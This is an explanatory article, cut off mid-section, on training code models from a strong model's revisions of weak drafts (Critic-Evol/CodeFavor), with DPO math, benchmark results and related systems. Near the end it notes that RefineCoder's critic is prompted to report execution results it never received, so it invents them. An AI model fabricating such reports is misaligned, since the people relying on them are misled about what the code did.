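# Critic-and-Revise Preference Data for Code: Training on a Strong Model's Revisions of a Weak Model's Drafts

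## How a critic's revision becomes a training pair

Two language models produce critic-and-revise preference data for code. A smaller draft model writes a first answer to a programming task. A larger critic model reviews the draft and rewrites it if it finds a weakness worth fixing. Developers keep both versions, mark the rewrite as the better one and train another model on the comparison. Because this method needs neither human annotators nor test suites, it can produce tens of thousands of examples. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced one version, Critic-Evol, as part of CodeFavor, a framework for training models that compare pieces of code.

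Nobody checks the preference label, however. The revision is labeled better because it came second, so the critic's mistakes and stylistic habits enter the data along with its good advice. How much of this the trained model learns depends partly on the kind of model and the loss function.

### Preference pairs and their two uses

A preference pair consists of one instruction and two answers to it, one marked chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). Developers usually train on pairs after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate given answers. A pair also gives the model an answer to avoid, which imitation alone does not. Pairs are often easier to collect, too, because people can often judge which of two answers is better more easily than they can write an expert answer, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

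The pair can be used to train a preference model, which predicts which of two answers is better. The common form, also known as a reward model, gives each answer $y$ to an instruction $x$ a score $r(x, y)$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, the probability that an answer with score $r_1$ beats one with score $r_2$ is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's. CodeFavor's models instead take both pieces of code as input and output either a single letter, "A" or "B", or a short analysis that ends in a verdict. Any of these models can rank candidate programs, label further pairs or supply the reward in reinforcement learning.

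The other use is to train the code generator, the model that writes the code, on the pair itself. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the usual method. Before it, developers first fitted a reward model and then ran reinforcement learning, which pushed the language model towards high scores and penalised it for drifting from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known solution to that problem: the best model gives each answer its old probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, divided by a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this equation for the reward gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of the new probability over the old, plus a term that depends on the instruction alone. A comparison of two answers to the same instruction uses only the difference between their rewards, so the extra term cancels, and with it goes the need for a separate reward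 model. For a single pair the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)$$

and training minimises its average over all pairs. The symbols are these:

- $x$ is the instruction, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one ($w$ and $l$ stand for winner and loser).
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer $y$. Its logarithm is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, the word fragments in which a language model writes.
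- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the generator from before DPO began.
- $\Delta_w$ is the change in the chosen answer's log-probability since then, $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$, and $\Delta_l$ is the same difference for the rejected answer.
- $\beta$ sets how tightly the loss holds the generator to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues use 0.1 by default.

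For a pair with $\beta = 0.1$, the generator and the reference model start out identical, so $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are both zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0)$, about 0.69. Suppose that after some training, the chosen answer's log-probability is 2 above the reference model's value and the rejected answer's is 3 below. The chosen answer is now about seven times as likely as before and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. The margin, $\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)$, is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, the loss is $-\log 0.62$, about 0.47. If the chosen answer's log-probability had instead fallen by 3 and the rejected answer's had risen by 2, the margin would be −0.5 and the loss about 0.97.

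Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$. In the example, $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ has dropped from 0.50 to 0.38, so the pair now has less weight than it did at the start. A pair that the generator still ranks incorrectly has more. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability, so it doesn't determine where each probability ends up. This matters when the two answers share most of their text. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and steadier training among the method's advantages over the older two-stage procedure.

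The loss takes the instruction, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. It has no input for the reason why one is better.

### Three ways of making pairs

A training pair requires two answers to the same instruction and a basis for preferring one of them. Traditionally, human annotators choose the better answer. Liu and colleagues point out that for code, this requires experienced developers to analyse and test each program in detail, and that their preferences differ. Three automatic procedures can replace human annotators.

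A developer can have a language model, called an LLM judge, pick the better of two answers without rewriting either. The two answers may both come from the model in training or from other models. The judge can compare any code in any language, finished or not, and can weigh readability as well as correctness. But it does not run the code, so the label is only as good as its reading of the code. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026), a study of reward models for code, cites evidence that general-purpose models are poorly calibrated evaluators when they have no reference solution to compare with.

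Tests can also decide which answer is chosen and which is rejected. The developer samples several programs for one task, runs them, and pairs one that passes with one that fails. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) describes several methods in this family. PLUM has GPT-4 write the test cases that validate and rank the solutions, while CodeDPO has the model generate and validate its own material and aims for efficiency as well as correctness. Execution results are harder to dispute than opinions, but Paul and colleagues describe several restrictions. The code must be self-contained, without external dependencies, which rules out most real code. Most code in languages that compile whole modules at once, such as Rust, Go and Swift, is also excluded. Where no tests exist, models have to write them, and the resulting tests can be brittle or wrong. Pass/fail labels are also coarse.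 In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) observe that a program that fails on one narrow edge case gets the same label as one that is wrong throughout, so they test each function separately.

The remaining option is to have a critic revise a draft. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, put the difference from judging into two lines. With $M$ for the model that they want to improve, a judge works on two samples,

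$$y_1, y_2 = M(x), M(x) \qquad\qquad y_w, y_l = \text{Judge}(x, y_1, y_2)$$

while a reviser takes one sample and writes the other answer itself:

$$y_l = M(x) \qquad\qquad y_w = \text{Reviser}(x, y_l)$$

In the second pair of equations no comparison takes place. The sample is the loser and the revision is the winner by definition.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that revisions make cleaner contrasts than independent samples. Two independent samples differ in length, layout and choice of method as well as in quality, so it is unclear which difference earned the label. A revision that keeps most of the draft introduces fewer differences, but some can still be irrelevant to the correction. In their example, which comes from general chat rather than code, the prompt contains a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris. The draft at one point counts only two in Paris. GPT-4 Turbo,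 acting as reviser, corrects the number and keeps the answer's outline, but also adds an unrequested remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". Training on this pair favours both the correction and the remark, because both appear in the chosen answer.

### The steps of Critic-Evol

Critic-Evol applies the reviser's scheme to short Python tasks. Liu and colleagues took their instructions from Self-OSS-Instruct, a public collection of programming exercises. They used two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama 3 8B Instruct as the draft model and the 70B version as the critic.

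First, a model drafts an answer. Liu and colleagues want this model to be "suitably weak but functional", so that its drafts are real attempts at the task but leave room for improvement. They call this step fault sampling, although it does not establish that a given draft has a fault.

The critic then receives the instruction and the draft in one long prompt, which opens with five worked examples. In one of them, a square-root function calls Python's math module without importing it. The sample answer identifies the missing import, states that the function should follow the instruction and run without bugs, and gives a corrected version. The rules after the examples require the critic to first write a reflection on the draft's noticeable weaknesses. If it considers the draft "good enough without significant space for improvements", it stops there, and the draft yields no pair. In the published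 run, the critic stopped at this point for 17.9% of drafts.

Otherwise, the critic names a criterion, which is the way the code should improve. Liu and colleagues tell it to focus on one significant weakness in correctness, efficiency, security or conciseness and to ignore trivial matters such as missing type hints, docstrings or input validation. A significant weakness in conciseness is therefore enough reason to rewrite the code, just as one in correctness is.

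The critic next writes the revision, followed by a few lines of feedback. In the published example, the feedback comes under a heading about how the second attempt improves on the first, which presupposes that it does. The critic does all this in a single pass, and the procedure never executes either version.

Each record in the dataset contains the instruction, the draft, the revision and the criterion, with the revision as the chosen answer. Liu and colleagues then remove the comments from the code, because a confident comment can make faulty code "sound right". They also add a copy of each pair with the two programs in reverse order, so that the preference model cannot learn to favour a program because of its position.

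### The get_all_words example

The example that Liu and colleagues print to illustrate the prompt is a simple exercise. The record it produces looks like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Write a function `get_all_words(text)` that returns a dictionary of the words in a text and how often each occurs |
| Draft (rejected) | Splits the text at the spaces, then goes through the words in a loop, puts each into lower case and adds one to its count |
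| Revision (chosen) | Puts the whole text into lower case, splits it and hands the list to `Counter`, a counting tool in Python's standard library |
| Criterion | "The code should be concise and efficient." |

In its reflection, the critic first writes that the draft "correctly implements the instruction". It then proposes a shorter way to do the same thing, and the draft becomes the rejected answer for that reason.

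The statement about correctness is doubtful. The instruction includes a sample sentence, the one about the quick brown fox and the lazy dog, and an expected output in which "dog" has a count of one. The sample sentence ends in a full stop, and splitting at the spaces leaves the full stop attached to the last word, so the draft returns an entry for "dog." and none for "dog". The critic missed this defect and objected to a matter of taste. Its revision, which it marked as better, splits the text in the same way and returns the same wrong entry.

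The rewrite also doesn't quite match the critic's description of it. The reflection recommends a dictionary comprehension, a compact Python construction for building dictionaries, but the revision doesn't contain one. The feedback describes the revision as more efficient, which may well be true because the library's `Counter` is well optimised, but nobody timed the two functions.

A test-based method would not have made a pair from these two programs. Both fail a test that requires an exact match to the sample output, and both pass one that ignores punctuation. They differ in style, and perhaps slightly in speed.

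This need not harm a preference model, which receives the instruction, both programs and the criterion, and predicts which program better meets that criterion. From this record it learns to prefer the `Counter` version when the criterion is concise and efficient code, which is reasonable. If a user asks about correctness instead, the criterion is different, and the model has other records to learn that from. Reward models that score by stated criteria have since grown a good deal. Paul and colleagues trained a family of them on more than 350,000 pairs covering correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security, and users can choose which of the five should count.

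Ordinary DPO, by contrast, has no term for the criterion in its loss, so it uses the same record only as an instruction with a better and a worse answer. Each step then lowers the probability of a plain counting loop that the critic itself had called correct. The push is as strong as it would be if the draft had contained a security hole, because the weight on a pair depends on $\beta$ and on how the generator currently ranks the two answers, not on how serious the fault is. A generator trained on many such records should drift towards the critic's idea of tidy code, whether or not it makes fewer errors.

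Concise code is a reasonable goal, but DPO in its usual form cannot distinguish a preference for concise code from a preference for code that works. Developers could avoid some of this confusion by writing the criterion into the instruction, so that the generator learns to be concise when someone asks for concise code, or by keeping only the records whose criterion concerns correctness. Liu and colleagues mention that developers can use preference data to train a generator directly or through a preference model. CodeFavor trains preference models, so its results do not show how the same pairs would affect a generator trained on them directly.

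### Forerunners

Critique followed by revision predates its use for code pairs. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used it to make a chat assistant less harmful. They gave an instruction-following model prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The model criticised its own answer against a written principle, drawn at random from a set of sixteen, and then rewrote the answer to address the criticism. They repeated the process up to four times per prompt and fine-tuned a model to imitate the revisions.

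Their preference pairs came from a second stage, in which the fine-tuned model wrote two new answers and a feedback model chose the less harmful one, again by reference to a principle. They did not pair an answer with its own revision. In current terms, the first stage was SFT on revisions and the second used an LLM judge. Critic-Evol takes the revision from the first stage and the chosen-rejected format from the second, but does not use a judge to choose between answers.

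*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the models that Liu and colleagues later used, describes data closer to a revised pair. Meta's annotators compared answers from two different models and marked which they preferred and how strongly, on a four-level scale. Some then improved the preferred answer, either by editing it themselves or by giving the model feedback and having it rewrite. This produced rankings of three answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Meta trained its reward model on the rankings and used the most recent batches of preference data for DPO, with $\beta$ at 0.1. Coding made up about 7% of the comparisons. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues interpret the editing step as an attempt to widen the quality gap between the answers, whereas their own method tries to keep the two texts similar.

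In Meta's procedure, a person compared two answers before anyone edited one of them. Meta also trained only on pairs in which the annotator had rated the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better". In Critic-Evol, a single model reviews, edits and, in effect, ranks the answers.

### Where error can enter

Errors can get in at four points, and they have different consequences.

The critic decides whether to revise each draft. If it passes a faulty draft (a false acceptance), the dataset loses a potential pair but gains no wrong one. If it calls a correct draft faulty (a false rejection), the dataset gains a pair in which correct code is the rejected answer. The prompt makes false rejections more likely than a plain search for bugs would, because it also asks about efficiency and conciseness, and a determined reviewer could shorten most working programs. The critic sent back 82.1% of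 the drafts, but one cannot tell from that figure alone how many of them were faulty.

Even when a draft needs revision, the critic can misdiagnose the problem. Bai and colleagues found that their largest model's critiques "often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms", although the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. When they skipped the critique and asked directly for a revision, small models did worse, but large models showed no noticeable difference. If that carries over to code, a wrong diagnosis may do limited damage to the rewrite, but it would still make the criterion wrong, and a preference model relies on the criterion to interpret the pair.

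More recent evidence from code suggests that LLM judges err towards rejection. Nechnech and colleagues broke programs up into functions, labelled each function right or wrong by running automatically generated unit tests, and trained code generators on the labels. They then replaced the test results with an LLM judge's verdicts. The judge agreed moderately well with the tests but reported too many failures, and training on its verdicts gave worse results. Labelling single functions differs from reviewing and rewriting a whole draft, as a critic does, and generated tests also make mistakes. Still, a critic with the same tendency would produce many false rejections.

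The rewrite can go wrong even when the diagnosis is right. The critic may break something that worked, which makes the chosen answer the worse one. It may leave a fault in place, as with the full stop in `get_all_words`. Or it may change more than the diagnosis called for. As a minor example, the corrected square-root code in the Critic-Evol prompt adds the missing import but also drops the draft's type annotations, so training on such a pair would reward both changes.

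Finally, Critic-Evol always labels the revision as the chosen answer, and no later step can overturn that label. CodeFavor's other source of data, Commit-Instruct, turns changes from real software projects into pairs. It asks the critic whether each change clearly improves the code and discards the change if the answer is no. Critic-Evol doesn't ask the critic this about its own revision. Running both versions against a set of tests would catch many of the pairs in which the revision is worse than the draft. Requiring the draft to fail and the revision to pass would also discard every pair about speed or style. A milder rule, that the revision must pass every test the draft passes, would keep those pairs and still remove rewrites that break working code. Both rules need tests and code that runs on its own, which the critic was supposed to make unnecessary.

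## What the Critic-Evol experiments found

Liu and colleagues applied neither rule. They don't describe running any tests on the drafts or the revisions, and their released data-generation commands take only a file of drafts and the name of a critic. Nobody knows, then, how many of the pairs are inverted, meaning that the chosen program is the worse one. The evidence for the method is indirect, since it comes from measuring how well models trained on the pairs compared other programs.

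### The dataset and the benchmark

The programming tasks come from a collection that Wei, Cassano and colleagues generated with StarCoder2-15B, an open code model, without human annotators. Llama 3 8B drafted solutions to 50,661 of these tasks, and the critic's revisions gave 41,595 pairs. Adding a reversed copy of each pair brought the total to about 83,000 training examples.

To test the trained models, Liu and colleagues built CodePrefBench, a benchmark of 1,364 pairs of programs, each with an instruction and a criterion. The pairs fall into four categories, each with its own kind of answer key:

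| Category | Pairs | Programs | Basis of the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 660 | A human-written solution and a language model's failed attempt | Large test suites |
| Efficiency | 352 | Faster and slower correct solutions to the same task | Number of processor instructions on demanding inputs |
| Security | 207 | Code with a vulnerability and GPT-4o's repair of it | Static analysers, which scan code for weaknesses without running it |
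| Developer preference | 145 | Two answers from the model DeepSeek V2 | Three developers without conflicting choices |

Guessing scores 50%, and a model that doesn't choose gets half a point. Liu and colleagues average the first three categories with equal weight, so the 207 security pairs count as much as the 660 correctness pairs.

The first and third keys are unintentionally linked to who wrote the code. In every correctness pair a person wrote the right answer and a model wrote the wrong one, while in the security pairs GPT-4o wrote the right one. A model that favored machine-written code would therefore lose points on correctness and might gain some on security, regardless of how well it understood either. Liu and colleagues stripped the comments from these programs, which removes one clue to authorship. They also had GPT-4o write new instructions for the security pairs, because some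 of the originals described the insecure version. One had asked for a SHA-1 hash, so the safer program, which used SHA-256, appeared not to follow the instruction.

### Revisions compared with commits

The companion method, Commit-Instruct, starts from commits, the recorded changes that programmers make to a project. Llama 3 70B explains each change before deciding whether to keep it. For example, it accepted a commit that replaced file-format strings such as "application/pdf" with named constants, but rejected one that kept a program from stopping when an optional package was missing, which many programmers would call an improvement. For each accepted commit, the model writes an instruction and a criterion, and rephrases the old and new code to bring out the change. The rephrased new code is the chosen answer. Of 22,469 Python commits, 91.9% passed, which gave 20,641 pairs.

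Liu and colleagues trained four small models on each source, in both the single-letter and the short-analysis version. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and output | Correctness, untrained | Correctness, commits | Correctness, revisions | Average, untrained | Average, commits | Average, revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, letter | 48.5 | 55.5 | 64.1 | 64.5 | 69.3 | 74.5 |
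| Mistral 7B, analysis | 48.5 | 48.0 | 57.7 | 64.5 | 69.9 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, letter | 49.5 | 54.4 | 58.3 | 70.6 | 73.0 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, analysis | 49.5 | 48.9 | 58.3 | 70.6 | 72.1 | 75.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, letter | 52.4 | 52.3 | 55.5 | 60.1 | 68.8 | 72.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, analysis | 52.4 | 51.8 | 57.9 | 60.1 | 75.3 | 75.9 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, letter | 51.4 | 54.5 | 59.8 | 68.0 | 76.6 | 75.3 |
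| Mistral Nemo 12B, analysis | 51.4 | 48.2 | 56.8 | 68.0 | 73.1 | 76.8 |

Revisions did better than commits on correctness in all eight comparisons, by 3 to 10 points, and had a higher average score in seven. On efficiency, each did better in four. The largest efficiency gap was nearly 9 points in favor of commits, in the single-letter version of Mistral Nemo.

Liu and colleagues point out that scores tend to rise with the amount of data, and Critic-Evol supplied twice as many pairs. But quantity can't be the whole explanation, because when they trained on both sets together, the average was higher than with revisions alone in four cases, lower in three and the same in one. Resemblance to the benchmark may matter more. Critic-Evol pairs and CodePrefBench's correctness pairs are both short exercises with a language model's attempt as the rejected answer. Outright copying is unlikely, since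 at most 1.7% of the benchmark's right answers closely matched the text of a chosen program in the training data. However, a text comparison would miss the same algorithm written differently.

The final CodeFavor models average the weights of two models, one trained on each source. The headline improvement of up to 28.8% comes from the one based on Gemma 2 9B, whose average score rose from 60.1 to 77.4. Security accounts for 14.6 of the 17.3 points gained, and that part of the rise has little to do with reading code. Judging by the uncertainty range that Liu and colleagues give, the untrained Gemma made no choice in about 95% of the security pairs and received half a point for each. After training it did choose, and its security score rose from 52.7 to 96.6. Its correctness score rose from 52.4 to 57.0.

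### Changing the size of the draft model and the critic

Liu and colleagues also repeated Critic-Evol with models of equal size in the two roles and trained the single-letter version of Mistral Nemo on each set of pairs.

| Draft model | Critic | Drafts passed | Correctness | Efficiency | Security | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 70B | 17.9% | 59.8 | 70.5 | 95.7 | 75.3 |
| 8B | 8B | 27.2% | 58.9 | 58.8 | 87.0 | 68.2 |
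| 70B | 70B | 21.6% | 60.7 | 70.2 | 89.4 | 73.4 |
| Mistral Nemo before training | – | – | 51.4 | 69.7 | 82.9 | 68.0 |

More drafts passed when one model played both roles. Liu and colleagues interpret this as self-bias, also called self-preference, a tendency to favour one's own output that earlier studies had found in LLM judges. The figures are consistent with self-bias, but they would probably look much the same without it.

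With the 70B model as critic, switching from 8B to 70B drafts raised the pass rate by 3.7 points. With 8B drafts, switching from the 70B to the 8B critic raised it by 9.3 points. Both switches had the critic reviewing its own work, so it may have been more lenient. But the first increase could also reflect better drafts, which should pass more often under any critic, and the second could reflect a weaker critic, which notices fewer faults in anyone's code. Separating these explanations would take a critic of about equal skill from an unrelated model family, which Liu and colleagues did not include.

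The 70B model still sent back 78.4% of its own drafts for revision, so any preference it had for its own writing was weak compared with the effect of the prompt, which favored revision.

The scores after training are more informative than the pass rates. Training on pairs made entirely by the 8B model left Mistral Nemo's average almost unchanged, at 68.2 compared with 68.0 before. Correctness and security improved, but efficiency fell by about 11 points. If the critic's feedback described speed-ups that its rewrites didn't deliver, that would produce this drop, though nobody timed the programs. Differences in the number of pairs are too small to explain it, since the 8B critic still supplied about 37,000. Liu and colleagues report one score per setting for a single base model, so gaps of a point or two mean little, but the drop in efficiency is several times larger than that.

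The results therefore support advising developers to use a large critic, at least for efficiency and security. The critic's size made almost no difference to correctness.

### A trained model that beats its critic

When Liu and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B, the critic, to choose between the two programs in each correctness pair, it was right 55.7% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Mistral 7B, trained on the critic's revisions, did better, at 64.1%.

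Chance is unlikely to explain the whole 8.4-point gap, since with 660 pairs the standard error of each score is about 1.9 points. But 64.1 is the best of eight results, and their mean is 58.6. The critic also did not choose in about 5% of the pairs. If it had chosen correctly in all of those, it would have scored 58.2. A typical trained model therefore leads the critic by only a few points, and only the single-letter version of Mistral 7B is far ahead.

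One explanation is that Critic-Evol never uses the critic's ability to compare answers. The revision is always the chosen answer, so the label is right whenever the revision improves on the draft, which depends on how well the critic writes code. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of drafts and 80% of revisions are correct, independently of each other. Only the revision is correct in 32% of pairs, and only the draft in 12%, so the label is right in 73% of the pairs where exactly one is correct. The true figure could be higher, because real revisions reuse much of the draft, so a correct draft should usually stay correct. Training can then average out some of the wrong labels if they follow no pattern.

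The experiment on model size offers some support. Llama 3 8B scored 49.5% as a judge of correctness, no better than chance, but pairs made from its revisions of its own drafts brought Mistral Nemo to 58.9%, about a point less than the 70B critic's pairs did. A critic evidently doesn't need to be good at comparing programs. However, the simple version of the argument, that the labels are right because a stronger programmer wrote the second version, doesn't explain this result, because the same model wrote both versions. Either Llama 3 8B fixed a fair number of faults when it revised its own code, or Mistral Nemo learned something other than correctness from the pairs.

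Practice at the task could explain part of the gain from revisions. Before training, the small models had never learned to answer this kind of question with a single letter, and any reasonable set of pairs might help them do so. Training on the commit data, which serves as a rough control, raised the single-letter version of Mistral 7B from 48.5 to 55.5, nearly half the gain from revisions. The versions that write an analysis gained nothing on correctness from commits but 5 to 9 points from revisions, so practice can't explain the whole gain.

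Style could also contribute. The critic's prompt asks for concise code, and the right answers in this category are reference solutions by human programmers, which may often be tidier than a model's failed attempt. If so, a trained model that had only learned to prefer tidy code would score above 50%. These models respond to surface features, since their accuracy on correctness fell by 4 to 6 points when Liu and colleagues left the comments in at test time. Liu and colleagues do not report how a trivial rule, such as always choosing the shorter program, would score.

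In one case study, two programs meant to extend a string to the shortest possible palindrome differ only in the line that sets the direction of a search. The human developers chose the right program, but the Mistral 7B model trained on Critic-Evol data chose the wrong one, as did Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of the time. In another, the task was to count lower-case letters with odd character codes, and the trained model accounted for the words "lower-case", which all three developers had missed. Two examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that the trained model is better at matching code to the wording of a task than at following an algorithm.

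If the labels are mostly right, the pairs should also be useful for training a code generator, but if the gain comes from style, a generator trained on them would learn the style. Running tests on a few hundred pairs and counting how often only the revision passes and how often only the draft passes would do much to show which explanation is right. This would take little effort because the tasks are short Python functions.

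### Removing the criterion

Liu and colleagues also tested whether their models use the criterion. They took two models trained on revisions and commits together and changed only the criterion in the test prompt. Normally it named the relevant category. In one variation they replaced it with a general statement about good code, and in another they left it empty.

| Model | Criterion at test time | Correctness | Efficiency | Security | Average |
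|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | Specific | 63.0 | 68.8 | 95.2 | 75.7 |
| | General | 61.4 | 70.2 | 92.3 | 74.6 |
| | Empty | 64.8 | 64.5 | 82.6 | 70.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Specific | 59.5 | 69.3 | 91.8 | 73.5 |
| | General | 58.2 | 65.3 | 91.8 | 71.8 |
| | Empty | 55.0 | 60.8 | 73.9 | 63.2 |

Leaving the criterion empty lowered scores by an average of 5 points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller. Security scores fell most for both models. A model that hasn't been told to consider attackers can miss a vulnerability, whereas the instruction already implies that the code should work. That would explain why Mistral Nemo's correctness score didn't fall.

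These models were trained with a criterion in every example, so an empty field was also unfamiliar to them. Scores fell by only 1 or 2 points when the field held a general statement, which gives the models hardly more information about the category than an empty field does. Much of the larger drop with an empty field may therefore come from the unfamiliar format. The experiment also didn't test what happens when the criterion is missing during training, as it is in ordinary DPO.

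Paul and colleagues come closer to that in their 2026 work on reward models. An 8B model they trained on their mixed pairs without any criteria scored 87.9% on their benchmark. Their full model, trained with specific criteria in most examples and none in 15%, scored 89.8% when given a specific criterion at test time and 88.2% when given all five criteria at once. This suggests that stating a criterion helps mainly when it is specific, but that a model can learn most of these preferences from the programs alone. Their models score one program at a time and most of their data comes from other sources, so the 2-point difference is only a rough guide to how much Critic-Evol pairs would lose without criteria.

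### Agreement with developers

Training on revisions had little effect in the remaining CodePrefBench category. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which a model chose the program the developers preferred.

| Model | Untrained | Revisions, letter | Revisions, analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 58.3 | 61.4 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6 | 57.9 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 64.1 | 62.1 | 64.1 |
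| Mistral Nemo 12B | 66.2 | 62.1 | 61.4 |

Agreement fell in four cases, stayed the same in one and rose in three. On average, it rose by 0.3 points. With only 145 pairs, a score of around 65% has a standard error of about 4 points, since $\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35 / 145} \approx 0.04$. Most of the changes are no larger than that. The exception is the version of Llama 3 8B that writes an analysis, which agreed with the developers on 15 more pairs than before. Luck probably explains part of this gain, since it is the largest of eight changes.

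Training on the critic's revisions did not bring the models' code noticeably closer to what developers would choose, but the sample is too small to rule out a real change of several points in either direction.

Liu and colleagues used an unusual set of pairs. They began with 309 tasks, sampled eight answers to each and kept the two whose text differed most. Three developers then chose the answer they would use. Removing ties and conflicting choices left only 145 pairs, presumably the clearer cases. Even so, Mistral Large 2, the best model in the study, agreed with the developers on only 71.7% of them.

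Developers are also an imperfect standard. The same team of 18 judged the pairs with objective answers, and the majority vote of three developers was right on 84.9% of the correctness pairs, compared with 68.9% for the best language model. On efficiency they scored 74.9%, below several models. On security they scored 59.7%, mostly because they called 73.9% of the pairs equally secure. When they did choose one as more secure, they were right about 87% of the time. Each judgement took a developer 7.8 minutes on average.

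Later work suggests that newer models also agree only weakly with developers. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, had 73 experts rate about 3,000 pairs of Python programs that differed in comments, modularity, complexity or readability. When shown a Fibonacci function with few comments and one with many, two experts leaned clearly towards few and a third strongly preferred many. Most of the language models gave extreme ratings, while the experts' ratings were more evenly spread. GPT-5 mini matched the experts' overall distribution but often disagreed with them on individual pairs. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that a model's score on established judge benchmarks correlates only weakly with its accuracy at predicting which completions and edits developers choose, so a model that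 improves on correctness pairs may not improve at predicting those choices.

### Use since 2024

No published work appears to replicate Critic-Evol with other models. *Do LLMs Understand Code Preference?*, a later version of the same work by Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, repeats the headline gain. Their public code includes example commands for stronger critics, including Llama 3.1 405B, but they report no results for these.

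Other researchers have used the benchmark more than the data. The 2025 survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* describes CodePrefBench as a test of whether models' preferences match developers', although developers supplied the answers for only about a tenth of it. Paul and colleagues included 173 of CodePrefBench's security pairs in their own benchmark.

Paul and colleagues expanded on the idea behind Commit-Instruct to build their training data. They collected 126,586 pairs from commits and kept only changes that project maintainers had merged and not reverted, and that several language models agreed had a single clear purpose. They did not use the Critic-Evol pairs, and the nearest equivalents in their data are 37,690 synthetic pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs. For correctness, they also had a model insert bugs into existing answers and used the damaged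 versions as the rejected ones, which gave 54,969 pairs. This avoids the risk that a rewrite fails to improve on the draft, although an inserted bug may not resemble the mistakes a model makes by itself.

Their largest model, with 32B parameters, is right on 94.3% of the correctness pairs in their benchmark. These pairs differ from those in CodePrefBench, but small and medium-sized preference models can clearly now do much better than chance on correctness. The result comes from all the sources together, so it does not isolate the value of revised pairs.

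In *BigCodeArena* (2025), reward models were generally more accurate when they were given each program's output along with its code. The same addition would suit Critic-Evol, because a critic that also saw a draft's output would be more likely to notice an entry for "dog." where the instruction asks for "dog".

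## Reports from systems that trained a code generator on revisions

Unlike the Critic-Evol experiments, three systems trained the code generator itself, though each changed the critic-and-revise method. *RefineCoder* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a critic to comment on a model's weaker answers without rewriting them. *ProSec* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) paired vulnerable code with the same model's repair of it. *Learning to Revise Reasoning with Segment-wise On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduced SEG-OPD, in which a teacher model rewrites single sentences of a student model's reasoning.

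| | Critic-Evol | RefineCoder | ProSec | SEG-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Llama 3 8B | The model in training | The model in training | The model in training |
| Criticism | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5-32B | A static analyser | None in words |
| Better answer | The critic | GPT-4o or the model in training | The model in training | A teacher of the same size |
| Check | None | The code runs | The analyser finds no weakness | The teacher's full solution is correct |
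| Training | Preference model | Imitation | Pairs | Pairs plus distillation |

In all three newer systems, the model being trained writes the drafts, so it learns from its own mistakes rather than another weak model's. None of the systems has a larger critic rewrite whole programs.

### RefineCoder

Zhou and colleagues started with 80,000 Python instructions and GPT-4o's answers to them. They fine-tuned a base model on this data and had it write five new answers to each instruction. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct compared these and GPT-4o's answer in pairs, rating both answers in each pair from 1 to 10. The researchers used the Elo formula, which is used to rank chess players, to turn the ratings into a score between 0 and 1 for each answer. They added one point if the code ran, without testing whether its output was correct, so a program that ran could never rank below one that didn't.

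If one of the model's own answers ranked first, it replaced GPT-4o's answer in the training data. If GPT-4o's answer ranked first, the Qwen model read it alongside the best of the model's own answers and wrote a critique saying what to improve. The training example then became a short conversation made up of the instruction, the weaker answer, the critique and GPT-4o's answer.

RefineCoder trains by imitation. Although the conversations contain a worse and a better program, the loss never compares them. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the base model again on the updated data and repeated the process three times. The critic's instructions forbid it to change any code, so its mistakes can enter the critique but not the target program. The critic must also play a user who runs the code and reports the result, but its prompt contains no results, so it has to make them up.

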